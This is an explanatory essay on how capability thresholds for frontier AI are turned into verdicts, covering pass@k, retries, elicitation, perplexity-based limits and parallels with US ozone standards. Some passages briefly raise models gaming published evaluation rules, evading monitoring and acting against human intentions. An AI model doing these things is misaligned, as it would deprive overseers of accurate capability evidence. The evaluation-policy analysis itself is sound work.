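# How averaging, retries and test definitions decide whether an AI model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

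## What a capability threshold is and how a test turns it into a verdict

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a policy requires some action, usually stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping a person with little training make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, test new models against these thresholds before release.

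Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold limits the computing power used to train a model. Developers can easily measure that power and forecast it before training, but it is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. People ultimately care about harm, but nobody can estimate it reliably for AI. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than computing power is, and are easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to help set them.

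### Who sets thresholds and what a crossing requires

Most capability thresholds come from the developers themselves, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that lawmakers have since built on these policies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their thresholds. Neither law specifies a test or a passing score for dangerous capability,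 so those choices stay largely with the developer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

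Google defines its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable routes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also provides for an "alert threshold" below each level, meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Reaching the alert threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. If the risk is acceptable and the model turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold.

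Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines its thresholds in words. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends requiring every frontier developer to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow. It lists its own plans separately because it will not commit to the industry-wide recommendations unless its competitors do too.

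At all three companies, people interpret the test scores before the company reaches a verdict. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" with human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The panel's finding rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on its recommendations. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

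A recent case went through the whole sequence in under a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. While testing continued, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework itself. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said further evidence showed that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released it two days later with strengthened protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

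The Critical threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many", how to test whether a system is "hardened", or how many attempts the model may make.

### Operational definitions

Physicists met this difficulty in the 1920s. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the American experimental physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a scientific concept means no more than the operations used to measure it: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The standard example is length. A surveyor lays a rod along a field, while an astronomer calculates a distance from the angles of incoming light, so strictly they have two concepts with one name. The shared name does no harm as long as the two procedures agree wherever both are possible, which only experiment can establish.

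W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers on quality control, applied the idea to commerce. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he wrote that an operational definition is one that people can do business with. It consists of a test of the object, a criterion for judging the result, and a yes-or-no decision on whether the object met the criterion.

Deming gave the example of a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". The label could mean half wool on average over this one blanket, or half wool over a month's production. A blanket with a woollen bottom half and a cotton top half might qualify. To settle the meaning, Deming proposed a procedure in which several small pieces are cut from random places on the blanket and a chemist measures the share of wool by weight in each. The blanket is accepted if the average is at least one half and the pieces do not differ too much. A different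 buyer could reasonably write a different procedure and reject the same blanket. Deming also denied that any true value lies behind the procedures, and held that changing the method of measurement simply produces a new number.

Like the label on the blanket, the term "critical cyber capability" doesn't specify how to test for it. A developer has to decide which targets count, how many the model must defeat, how many tries it gets at each, and whether one success in fifty tries is enough. A trigger rule is the full procedure that turns test results into "crossed" or "not crossed". A threshold with a complete trigger rule has an operational definition in Deming's sense.

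Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who build such tests professionally, reach a similar position in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. They want a capability threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, to correspond closely to the feared harm, and to be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They advise arguing about definitions while designing the test, because a dispute at the final assessment does far more damage. Their own example still leaves room for such a dispute. For a model that might help an insider attack critical infrastructure, they propose a possible threshold of being able to write malicious code that spreads inside a network and evades detection by standard security products "with high probability". Somebody would still have to put a number on "high probability" and decide how many runs are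 enough to estimate it.

### The four parts of an air-quality standard

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps these choices separate when it sets national limits on common outdoor pollutants. Each limit has an indicator, an averaging time, a form and a level. EPA's *Integrated Review Plan for the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2024) explains the reasoning behind each part for ozone, a main component of smog.

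The indicator is the pollutant that monitors measure. Ozone represents a family of pollutants, the photochemical oxidants, because it is the only one apart from nitrogen dioxide that monitoring stations routinely track. The averaging time is eight hours because volunteers in controlled studies had breathing problems after six to eight hours of exposure. The form is the statistic that officials compute from the readings. For ozone, they take each day's highest eight-hour average, find the fourth-highest of these in each year, and average that figure over three consecutive years. The level is the value they compare the result with, 0.070 parts per million.

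The form can decide whether a site meets the standard. The three worst days of each year don't count, however bad they were. A hypothetical monitor with fourth-highest readings of 0.068, 0.074 and 0.067 in successive years would meet the standard because the average is just under 0.070, although the middle year alone would have failed. EPA chose the fourth-highest day because a looser choice, such as the fifth-highest, would let more sites have peaks above the level. It averages over three years so that unusual weather doesn't keep moving a region in and out of compliance. EPA dropped an earlier form that counted days above the limit because health effects increase with concentration, which a count of days doesn't measure.

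An AI evaluation has the same four parts, whether or not anyone has written them down.

| Part | US ozone standard | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Ozone, standing for photochemical oxidants | Task suite, standing for the dangerous ability |
| Averaging time | Eight hours | Aggregation window: the attempts, tasks, models or months that go into one result |
| Form | Fourth-highest daily maximum of the year, averaged over three years | Statistic: for example the average success rate, or success at least once in five tries |
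| Level | 0.070 parts per million | Cut-off score |

A task suite is a fixed set of test problems. Like ozone, it stands in for something broader that is harder to measure. The aggregation window can be as short as a few attempts at one task, or it can be much longer. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the company can only judge over many months. The analogy with air regulation is imperfect here, because EPA treats its three-year average as part of the form, while in an AI test such a period is part of the window.

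Separate federal regulations also fix how stations must measure ozone and how officials must handle the data. AI developers' frameworks describe the equivalent, the conditions under which a model is tested, in general terms. OpenAI commits to using the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Google commits to applying "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power. Two careful testers could both follow either company's description and get different scores.

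### Attempts, votes and settings

Scores vary because a language model normally generates its answers with some randomness, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a particular task succeeds.

The plainest statistic is pass@1, the average of p over all the tasks in the suite. The next is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, again averaged over tasks. For one task the formula follows in two steps. A single attempt fails with chance 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

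pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.2 on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

A tester can also take a majority vote, counting a task as solved only when more than half of the attempts are right. If answers are short enough to compare, the tester may instead submit the most common one. A stricter rule requires every attempt to succeed, which happens with probability p^k.

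These statistics suit different users of a model. Pass@5 suits an attacker who can tell at once when an attempt has worked and loses little from four failures, like a burglar trying keys. Someone who cannot tell a sound laboratory procedure from a faulty one gains much less from getting one sound procedure in five attempts, so a majority vote is closer to what that person could achieve. The strictest count suits a plan in which every step has to work the first time.

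Test settings change p itself. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. A larger budget lets the model work longer and correct its mistakes. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeated attempts are nearly identical and pass@5 is barely higher than pass@1. At higher temperatures, attempts differ more, so retries can help more, though the average attempt may be worse.

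Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, budget and further training. Performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's skill, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompts that ask the model to reason step by step and best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test.

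### A worked example

Suppose a developer's policy is that a model crosses the threshold when it solves 50% of a suite of 20 hacking tasks. Suppose also that the tester knows the model's exact chance of success on each task, which never happens in practice. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 on 8 of the tasks and 0.2 on another 6. The model never solves the last 6.

With one attempt per task, the expected number of solved tasks is 8 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2 = 8.4, or 42% of the suite. The same arithmetic gives the other rows, with each task's chance of being solved changed to fit the statistic.

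| Statistic | Chance on each of the 8 easier tasks | Chance on each of the 6 harder tasks | Expected tasks solved, of 20 | Score | Verdict at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 8.4 | 42% | Not crossed |
| Majority of five | 0.99 | 0.06 | 8.3 | 41% | Not crossed |
| At least one of five (pass@5) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 12.0 | 60% | Crossed |
| All five correct | 0.59 | 0.0003 | 4.7 | 24% | Not crossed |

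Every row uses the same model, tasks and 50% cut-off, but the score ranges from 24% to 60%. The verdict therefore depends on a choice that is not stated in the developer's sentence. With two attempts per task the score is 50.4%, so a single retry is enough to cross the cut-off.

Most of the rise from 42% to 60% comes from the 6 harder tasks. Retries add nearly three solved tasks there, but less than one among the 8 easier tasks, which the model usually solves on the first attempt. Retries don't help with the 6 impossible tasks, so pass@k cannot exceed 70% on this suite. Pass@1 alone does not determine pass@5. For example, a model with a 0.42 chance of solving each of the 20 tasks would have the same pass@1, but its pass@5 would be about 93%.

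The other parts of the rule can change the result just as much. If the developer removed the 6 impossible tasks from the suite because it considered them uninformative about this model, pass@1 would rise to 60% with no change in the model. If a larger token budget raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 0.2 to 0.5, pass@1 would rise to 51%.

Chance also affects the verdict when the tester doesn't know the true success rates and has to run the tasks. If the tester tried each task once, the model would solve 10 or more of them about 19% of the time. In those cases the tester would declare that the model had crossed the threshold, even though its true pass@1 is 42%.

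### Where opinions divide

There are four main views on how to complete a sentence like the developer's. The first is that the policy should fix the tasks, attempts, statistic and cut-off in advance and define the threshold on the measurements, so that anyone can determine the verdict from the data. Statisticians call this a realizable standard, and the ozone limit is an example. The second is that the threshold should refer to an underlying quantity, such as the model's true success rate, which data can only estimate, so the policy must also state how much assurance the test has to provide. The third is that the threshold should apply to the best performance anyone can get out of the model, since a determined attacker will retry, spend more and pick the best result. The fourth is that informed people should weigh test scores as evidence, and that no formula written beforehand should decide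 the verdict.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is how much retries, budgets and sampling settings change the scores of real models. The second is how much the choice of averaging period changes a verdict. The third is whether publishing a rule in advance encourages developers, or the models themselves, to game it. The fourth is whether it is more tolerable to declare a crossing that has not happened or to miss one that has, and where the cut-off should be as a result.

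## The case for a fixed rule written in advance

Supporters of a fixed rule want a capability threshold to work like EPA's ozone limit. EPA decided how much ozone is dangerous when it wrote the rule, so anyone can now compute from a monitor's readings whether the air meets the limit, without judging the danger again.

Before a test, nobody knows which verdict a rule will produce, so people can discuss the cut-off on its merits. Afterwards, the developer has a finished model, a release date and competitors, and would much prefer to hear that the model is below the threshold. Acting on the opposite verdict can hurt its business. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". When a company's own leaders weigh the evidence after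 the fact, as OpenAI's do, they have a stake in the result. A rule fixed in advance leaves them less room to explain away a result they dislike.

A fixed rule is also easier to enforce. California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises to act when a model scores 50% on a named set of tasks, with a stated number of attempts, a court can use the test records to check whether the developer kept its promise. A court would struggle to show that a developer broke a promise to use "holistic judgment".

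### The ozone standard from 1971 to 2015

The ozone standard is a good test of these claims because EPA has rewritten it several times and had to justify each version in public.

| Year set | What monitors measure | Form | Level (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | All photochemical oxidants, one-hour average | No more than one hour a year above the level | 0.08 |
| 1979 | Ozone, one-hour average | No more than one day a year above the level, averaged over three years | 0.12 |
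| 1997 | Ozone, eight-hour average | Fourth-highest daily maximum of the year, averaged over three years | 0.08 |
| 2008 | Same | Same | 0.075 |
| 2015 | Same | Same | 0.070 |

The simplicity of the 1971 form caused problems. Two bad hours in one exceptionally hot summer counted as a violation, even if the years before and after were clean. A monitor that was out of order for half the summer was also less likely to record the second bad hour, so a city that measured less could look cleaner.

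In 1979 EPA replaced this "deterministic" form with what it calls a statistical one, under which attainment depended on the expected number of days per year above the level. It also made ozone the indicator and, after a new review of the health evidence, raised the level to 0.12. EPA's *Guideline for the interpretation of ozone air quality standards* explained to officials how to work with the new form. Federal regulations gave a formula for the expected number, so officials could still determine attainment from the data, even though the word "expected" suggests a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

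In 1997, EPA lengthened the averaging time from one hour to eight because of the studies of volunteers. It also replaced the count of days with a concentration, so that a very bad year would weigh more than a slightly bad one. Among the alternatives on which the agency had asked for comment, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (1997) describes a level of 0.09 over eight hours as roughly continuing the existing protection and 0.07 as "highly precautionary". The old limit of 0.12 over one hour was therefore about as strict as 0.09 over eight hours, and anyone who compared the two numbers without their averaging times would have misread the change. EPA first proposed using the third-highest day of the year but settled on the fourth-highest because it found no basis for a stricter choice.

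Two imaginary cities show how much depended on the form of the standard. In the first, ozone spikes to 0.14 for an hour on three days every summer and is low the rest of the time. This city fails the 1979 standard because it averages three days a year above the level, but it passes the 1997 standard, which ignores the three worst days. In the second city, ozone stays at 0.09 through ten long afternoons each summer and never rises higher. That city passes the 1979 standard but fails the 1997 one.

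EPA kept the 1997 form when it lowered the level in 2008 and again in 2015. In the 2008 review, it considered a percentile, which would ignore a fixed share of days instead of a fixed number, but rejected it because ozone seasons vary in length by location. A rule that ignored the worst 2% of days would ignore about seven days at a site that monitors all year, but only three at a site with a five-month season. EPA based the 2015 level mainly on controlled experiments on volunteers and on estimates of how often children playing outdoors would breathe the concentrations that had caused effects in those experiments.

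Nearly every version of the ozone standard led to a lawsuit. The city of Houston challenged the 1979 standard, arguing that natural ozone and other local conditions made it unattainable there. The federal appeals court in Washington held that attainability was irrelevant to setting the limit. Industry groups fought the 1997 standard up to the Supreme Court, which in 2001 unanimously rejected the claim that Congress had given EPA unconstitutional power. A year later the appeals court found the standard "neither arbitrary nor capricious". Industry groups then sued over the 2008 and 2015 revisions, arguing they were too strict, while environmental groups sued arguing they were too lax. Both times the court left the health-based limit in place.

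The suits were about what the rule should be. Once the rule was settled, a state whose monitor readings violated it had to write a plan to clean up its air, even if the state disagreed with EPA's reading of the science. Houston is the clearest example of a party that wanted a different result and could not get one. The litigation also shows a drawback of a fixed rule, since the argument over the 1997 standard lasted five years after EPA published it.

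### Rounding, gaps and the length of a day

Even with a form and a level set, whether a site passes can depend on some of the federal instructions for handling the data.

Rounding is the simplest example. EPA's 1997 ozone limit was 0.08 parts per million, and officials rounded results to two decimal places, so a site could average 0.084 and comply. In 2008 EPA lowered the limit to 0.075 and began using three decimal places. The stated limit fell by about 6%, but the highest passing average, to three decimal places, fell from 0.084 to 0.075, or about 11%. Under the current rule, officials drop any digits after the third decimal place. A site with fourth-highest readings of 0.071, 0.072 and 0.069 averages 0.0707, which is cut to 0.070 and passes. With ordinary rounding, the same site would be at 0.071 and fail.

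Missing data need a rule too. The 1979 standard used a formula to estimate how many days would have been above the level if the monitor had never stopped:

e = v + (v / n) × (N − n − z)

Here v is the number of days recorded above the level, n is the number of days with valid readings, N is the number of days the site should have measured, and z is the number of missing days that officials may assume were below the level because the readings just before and after them were low. The formula takes the share of measured days that were above the level and applies it to the missing days not counted in z.

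Suppose a site recorded two days above the level in its first year, one in its second and none in its third. With complete data, the average is exactly one day a year, and the site passes. If it measured on only 160 of 200 required days in the first year, and officials can't assume any of the 40 missing days were clean, the estimate for that year becomes 2 + (2/160) × 40 = 2.5. The three-year average rises to 1.17, and the site fails. If officials may treat all 40 days as clean, the average stays at one and the site passes.

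The present standard handles gaps differently. To show that it meets the standard, a site needs valid readings on at least 90% of the days in its ozone season, averaged over three years, and on at least 75% in each year. A site with less data can still fail if its readings put it above the level. The regulations treat hours the same way. An eight-hour average normally needs six hourly readings. When there are fewer, officials fill the gaps with zeros, and the average still counts if it is above the level.

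The definition of a "day" also had to change. Officials used to consider eight-hour periods starting at every hour of the day, so one bad night could produce the highest reading for two dates. Since 2015 they have used only the 17 periods that start between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. They may also exclude readings caused by exceptional events such as wildfires, which gives states a reason to look for such events.

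An AI evaluation raises the same questions. Test runs crash, servers time out, and models sometimes refuse a task. A complete trigger rule would specify whether a crashed run counts as a failure, gets repeated or drops out of the total, and whether 49.6% counts as half. The lopsided treatment of missing data also suits AI evaluations. A developer that finished only 60% of its planned runs should not be able to use them to clear a model, but if the model has already solved enough tasks to cross the threshold, the missing runs cannot change that result.

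### Numerical triggers in AI policy

Developers' early policies came closer to a fixed rule written in advance than their current ones do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, listed tasks that tested whether a model could act and copy itself without human help. An aggregate success rate of 50% on those tasks was one of the signs that the model needed the next tier of safeguards. The policy also required new tests each time a model's effective compute, a measure of training scale adjusted for more efficient methods, grew fourfold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

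Even the 50% figure was an incomplete rule, because "aggregate success rate" could mean the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of tasks the model solves at least once. In the worked example above, that difference alone moves the score from 42% to 60%. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with thresholds described in words. The triggers based on computing power had a different weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that AI laws in several jurisdictions largely assumed that capability comes from larger-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By then the leading companies were also improving models by letting them reason for longer before answering.

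*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes one scheme for turning scores into levels. The tester sorts tasks by difficulty, runs each several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls below a cut-off chosen beforehand, such as 10%. A separate analysis lists the combinations of capabilities that would make a given attack possible. The model poses that risk if it reaches the required level for every capability in at least one combination.

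Suppose a model succeeds on 98%, 85%, 40%, 12% and 1% of attempts at five rising levels of difficulty. It is at level 4 if the cut-off is 10%, but at level 2 if the cut-off is 50%. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information, but defends using one because somebody has to make a decision. The scheme fixes the statistic but leaves the number of runs, the token budget and the cut-off to whoever adopts it, so two companies could both follow it and still disagree about the same model.

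### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

The most ambitious recent call for a shared number comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His 22 November post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of T tokens,

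log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports that OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code and that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. With natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

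This measure appeals to someone who wants a fixed rule because the tester just feeds the model a fixed text and reads off probabilities. There are no retries to count, no temperature to choose and no scaffold to build, so the choices that moved the score from 24% to 60% in the worked example do not arise.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central part of the proposal, in which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

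OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles they set out. There should be "evolving limits" on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and going beyond each successive capability threshold should require a demonstration "that sufficient safeguards are in place".

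As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Pachocki offers his window of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast of when new abilities will appear, not as the limit. The "other measurements" are unnamed, and neither principle defines "sufficient". In Deming's terms, the proposal has a candidate test but no criterion and no decision. No company can breach it until someone sets the first limit and the condition for passing it. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, but that seems too harsh for a first step, since Pachocki explicitly asks for an industry standard that would set both.

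The test also needs a more precise definition, because log-perplexity is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity and would put them closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities add up to 100 for both. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal.

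Choosing the text is harder, because outsiders cannot repeat a measurement on OpenAI's private code and so cannot compute the verdict themselves, which was the main advantage of a fixed rule. A public text would solve that problem, but developers could then train on it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, meaning text kept out of training for use in the test. The post still supports using perplexity as one measure among several, and suggests that comparing successive models from the same company would be useful even before models from different companies can be compared.

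### Precision about the wrong thing

A rule can give everyone the same answer and still measure something that doesn't matter much. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this problem in a reply to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises solving problems and is rewarded for success.

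According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

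OpenAI's own data also support this. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning, which perplexity does not measure.

Perplexity can mislead even about prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity, because perplexity also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.0001 on the tenth. The second gives it 0.6 on six questions and 0.4 on the other four. If each model chooses the answer it thinks more likely, the first gets 90% right and the second 60%. But the first has a log-perplexity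 of 0.93, almost all of it from its one confident mistake, while the second has 0.67. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score.

EPA's reasons for abandoning its earlier forms support this objection. For 18 years the one-hour standard clearly determined whether short peaks were too high, but people in places that passed still breathed harmful concentrations for whole afternoons. Its count of days treated a day at 0.13 the same as a day at 0.20. Officials could have computed both results correctly without knowing how well the rule protected people's lungs.

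The best reply is that the 1979 rule was exact enough for researchers to test what it allowed. They exposed volunteers to air that met the standard and found that the volunteers had trouble breathing, and EPA then had to respond publicly with a new rule and defend it in court. With a looser standard, officials could have answered that they had taken long exposures into account all along. A fixed rule can also include more than one measure. Kaplan wants to track loss together with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far it speeds up AI research. A rule could set a cut-off for each and count the threshold as crossed when a model reaches any of them, although each measure would need its own instructions on attempts, budgets and missing data.

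A more serious difficulty is that AI can change faster than regulators revise their rules. EPA noted emerging evidence on six- to eight-hour exposures in August 1992 but decided in March 1993 to keep the one-hour standard. It adopted the eight-hour standard in 1997, and the appeals court rejected the last challenges in 2002. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its standards every five years. OpenAI released the first version of o1 four months after GPT-4o, and in that time pretraining loss stopped being a good guide to the capability of its best models. A fixed rule for AI would need reviews at least every few months, and a way to handle a model that arrives between reviews with abilities the rule does not measure.

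## The case for regulating the underlying quantity and stating the error rates

Even a fixed rule can give the wrong verdict. Ozone varies with the weather, so a monitor will sometimes record a run of bad days in a city with acceptable air, or an unusually clean year in a polluted one. A language model's score also varies by chance, because its attempts are random and the set of tasks is limited. Some statisticians therefore want a standard to specify the underlying quantity that matters and how often the test may give the wrong verdict.

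### Three kinds of standard

The statisticians Vic Barnett and Anthony O'Hagan worked out this position in a study for the UK's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, published in 1997 as *Setting Environmental Standards*. They distinguished three kinds of standard.

A realizable standard is a condition on the measurements, such as "no more than three days above 0.12 parts per million in three years at this monitor". Anyone with the readings can check whether it is met. An ideal standard is a condition on the pollution, or on some property of its probability distribution, such as the long-run average number of bad days a year. Evidence about health usually concerns such a quantity, but nobody can observe it directly. A statistically verifiable ideal standard combines an ideal standard with the level of assurance that a test must provide. It might require that a site whose long-run average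 is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Barnett and O'Hagan found both of the simpler kinds of standard unsatisfactory and recommended replacing them with the verifiable kind. Barnett and Bown (2002) report in *Statistically meaningful standards for contaminated sites using composite sampling* that the Royal Commission endorsed the recommendation in 1998. Their example comes from Australian rules on contaminated land, which let inspectors mix several soil samples and analyse the mixture once, but only if they divided the limit by the number of samples. The division guards against one heavily contaminated sample being hidden among clean ones. With a limit of 100 milligrams per kilogram and four samples, the mixture would have to be below 25, so a site with 30 everywhere would fail despite being well below the limit of 100. Barnett and Bown propose a less conservative rule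 that accounts for how much the soil varies.

### The ozone limit as a hypothesis test

The US ozone limit of 1979 mixed two of these kinds. Its limit of one expected day a year above 0.12 parts per million was an ideal standard, but officials checked it with a three-year average, so a site with complete data passed if it had no more than three days above that level in three years. Peter Guttorp, a statistician at the University of Washington, examined this procedure in *Setting Environmental Standards* (2000), a paper that shares its main title with the book. Under the law of large numbers, the average of many observations settles near the expected value, but Guttorp points out that EPA was relying on this law with only three observations.

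Guttorp treats the rule as a hypothesis test, a procedure that rejects a starting assumption only when the data would be improbable if it were true. The starting assumption here is that the site violates the limit, since Guttorp reads the Clean Air Act as treating a false all-clear as the worse mistake. Suppose that the true average is exactly one bad day a year and that days are independent. The number of bad days in three years, N, then very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with a mean of 3:

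P(N = k) = 3^k × e^(−3) / k!

The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 bad days add up to 0.647, so a site on the boundary passes about 65% of the time, and a site slightly over it passes almost as often. Guttorp writes that "no statistician would even consider" an error rate this high. To keep the error rate at 5%, officials would have to fail any site with even one bad day in three years.

The same formula, with a different mean, gives the chance of failing at other levels of pollution.

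| True average of bad days a year | Chance of failing under EPA's rule (four or more in three years) | Chance of failing under the 5% test (one or more in three years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 89% |
| 1 | 35% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 99% |
| 2 | 85% | Over 99% |

The stricter test catches nearly every dirty site, but it also fails most of the clean ones. Guttorp acknowledges in the 2006 version of the paper that the test is not very powerful, even though it is the most powerful available at that error rate. A count of rare days at one monitor over three years contains too little information to separate good sites from bad ones. Barnett and O'Hagan had made the same calculation, and *A Preliminary Statistical Examination of the Effects of Uncertainty and Variability*, by Cox, Guttorp and colleagues, reports their figure of about 0.35 for the chance that a site just inside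 the limit fails.

A graph of either column against the true average is an operating characteristic curve. Bisgaard and Hunter (1986), in *Studies in Quality Improvement*, had already argued that regulators should publish such a curve with every limit on a pollutant, and should choose the curve they want before writing the rule. They noticed that almost all the public debate over the 1979 revision was about the level of the limit, and little was about the procedure for deciding whether a site complied, which was in an appendix. Yet the natural variability of the result was about as large as the change in level under debate.

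Bisgaard and Hunter also objected that counting days wasted data, since a peak of 0.119 counted the same as one of 0.02. They showed that a standard method from industrial quality control, which uses the average and spread of all the daily peaks, would flag fewer clean sites and detect more dirty ones.

### What the ozone rules imply about the distribution

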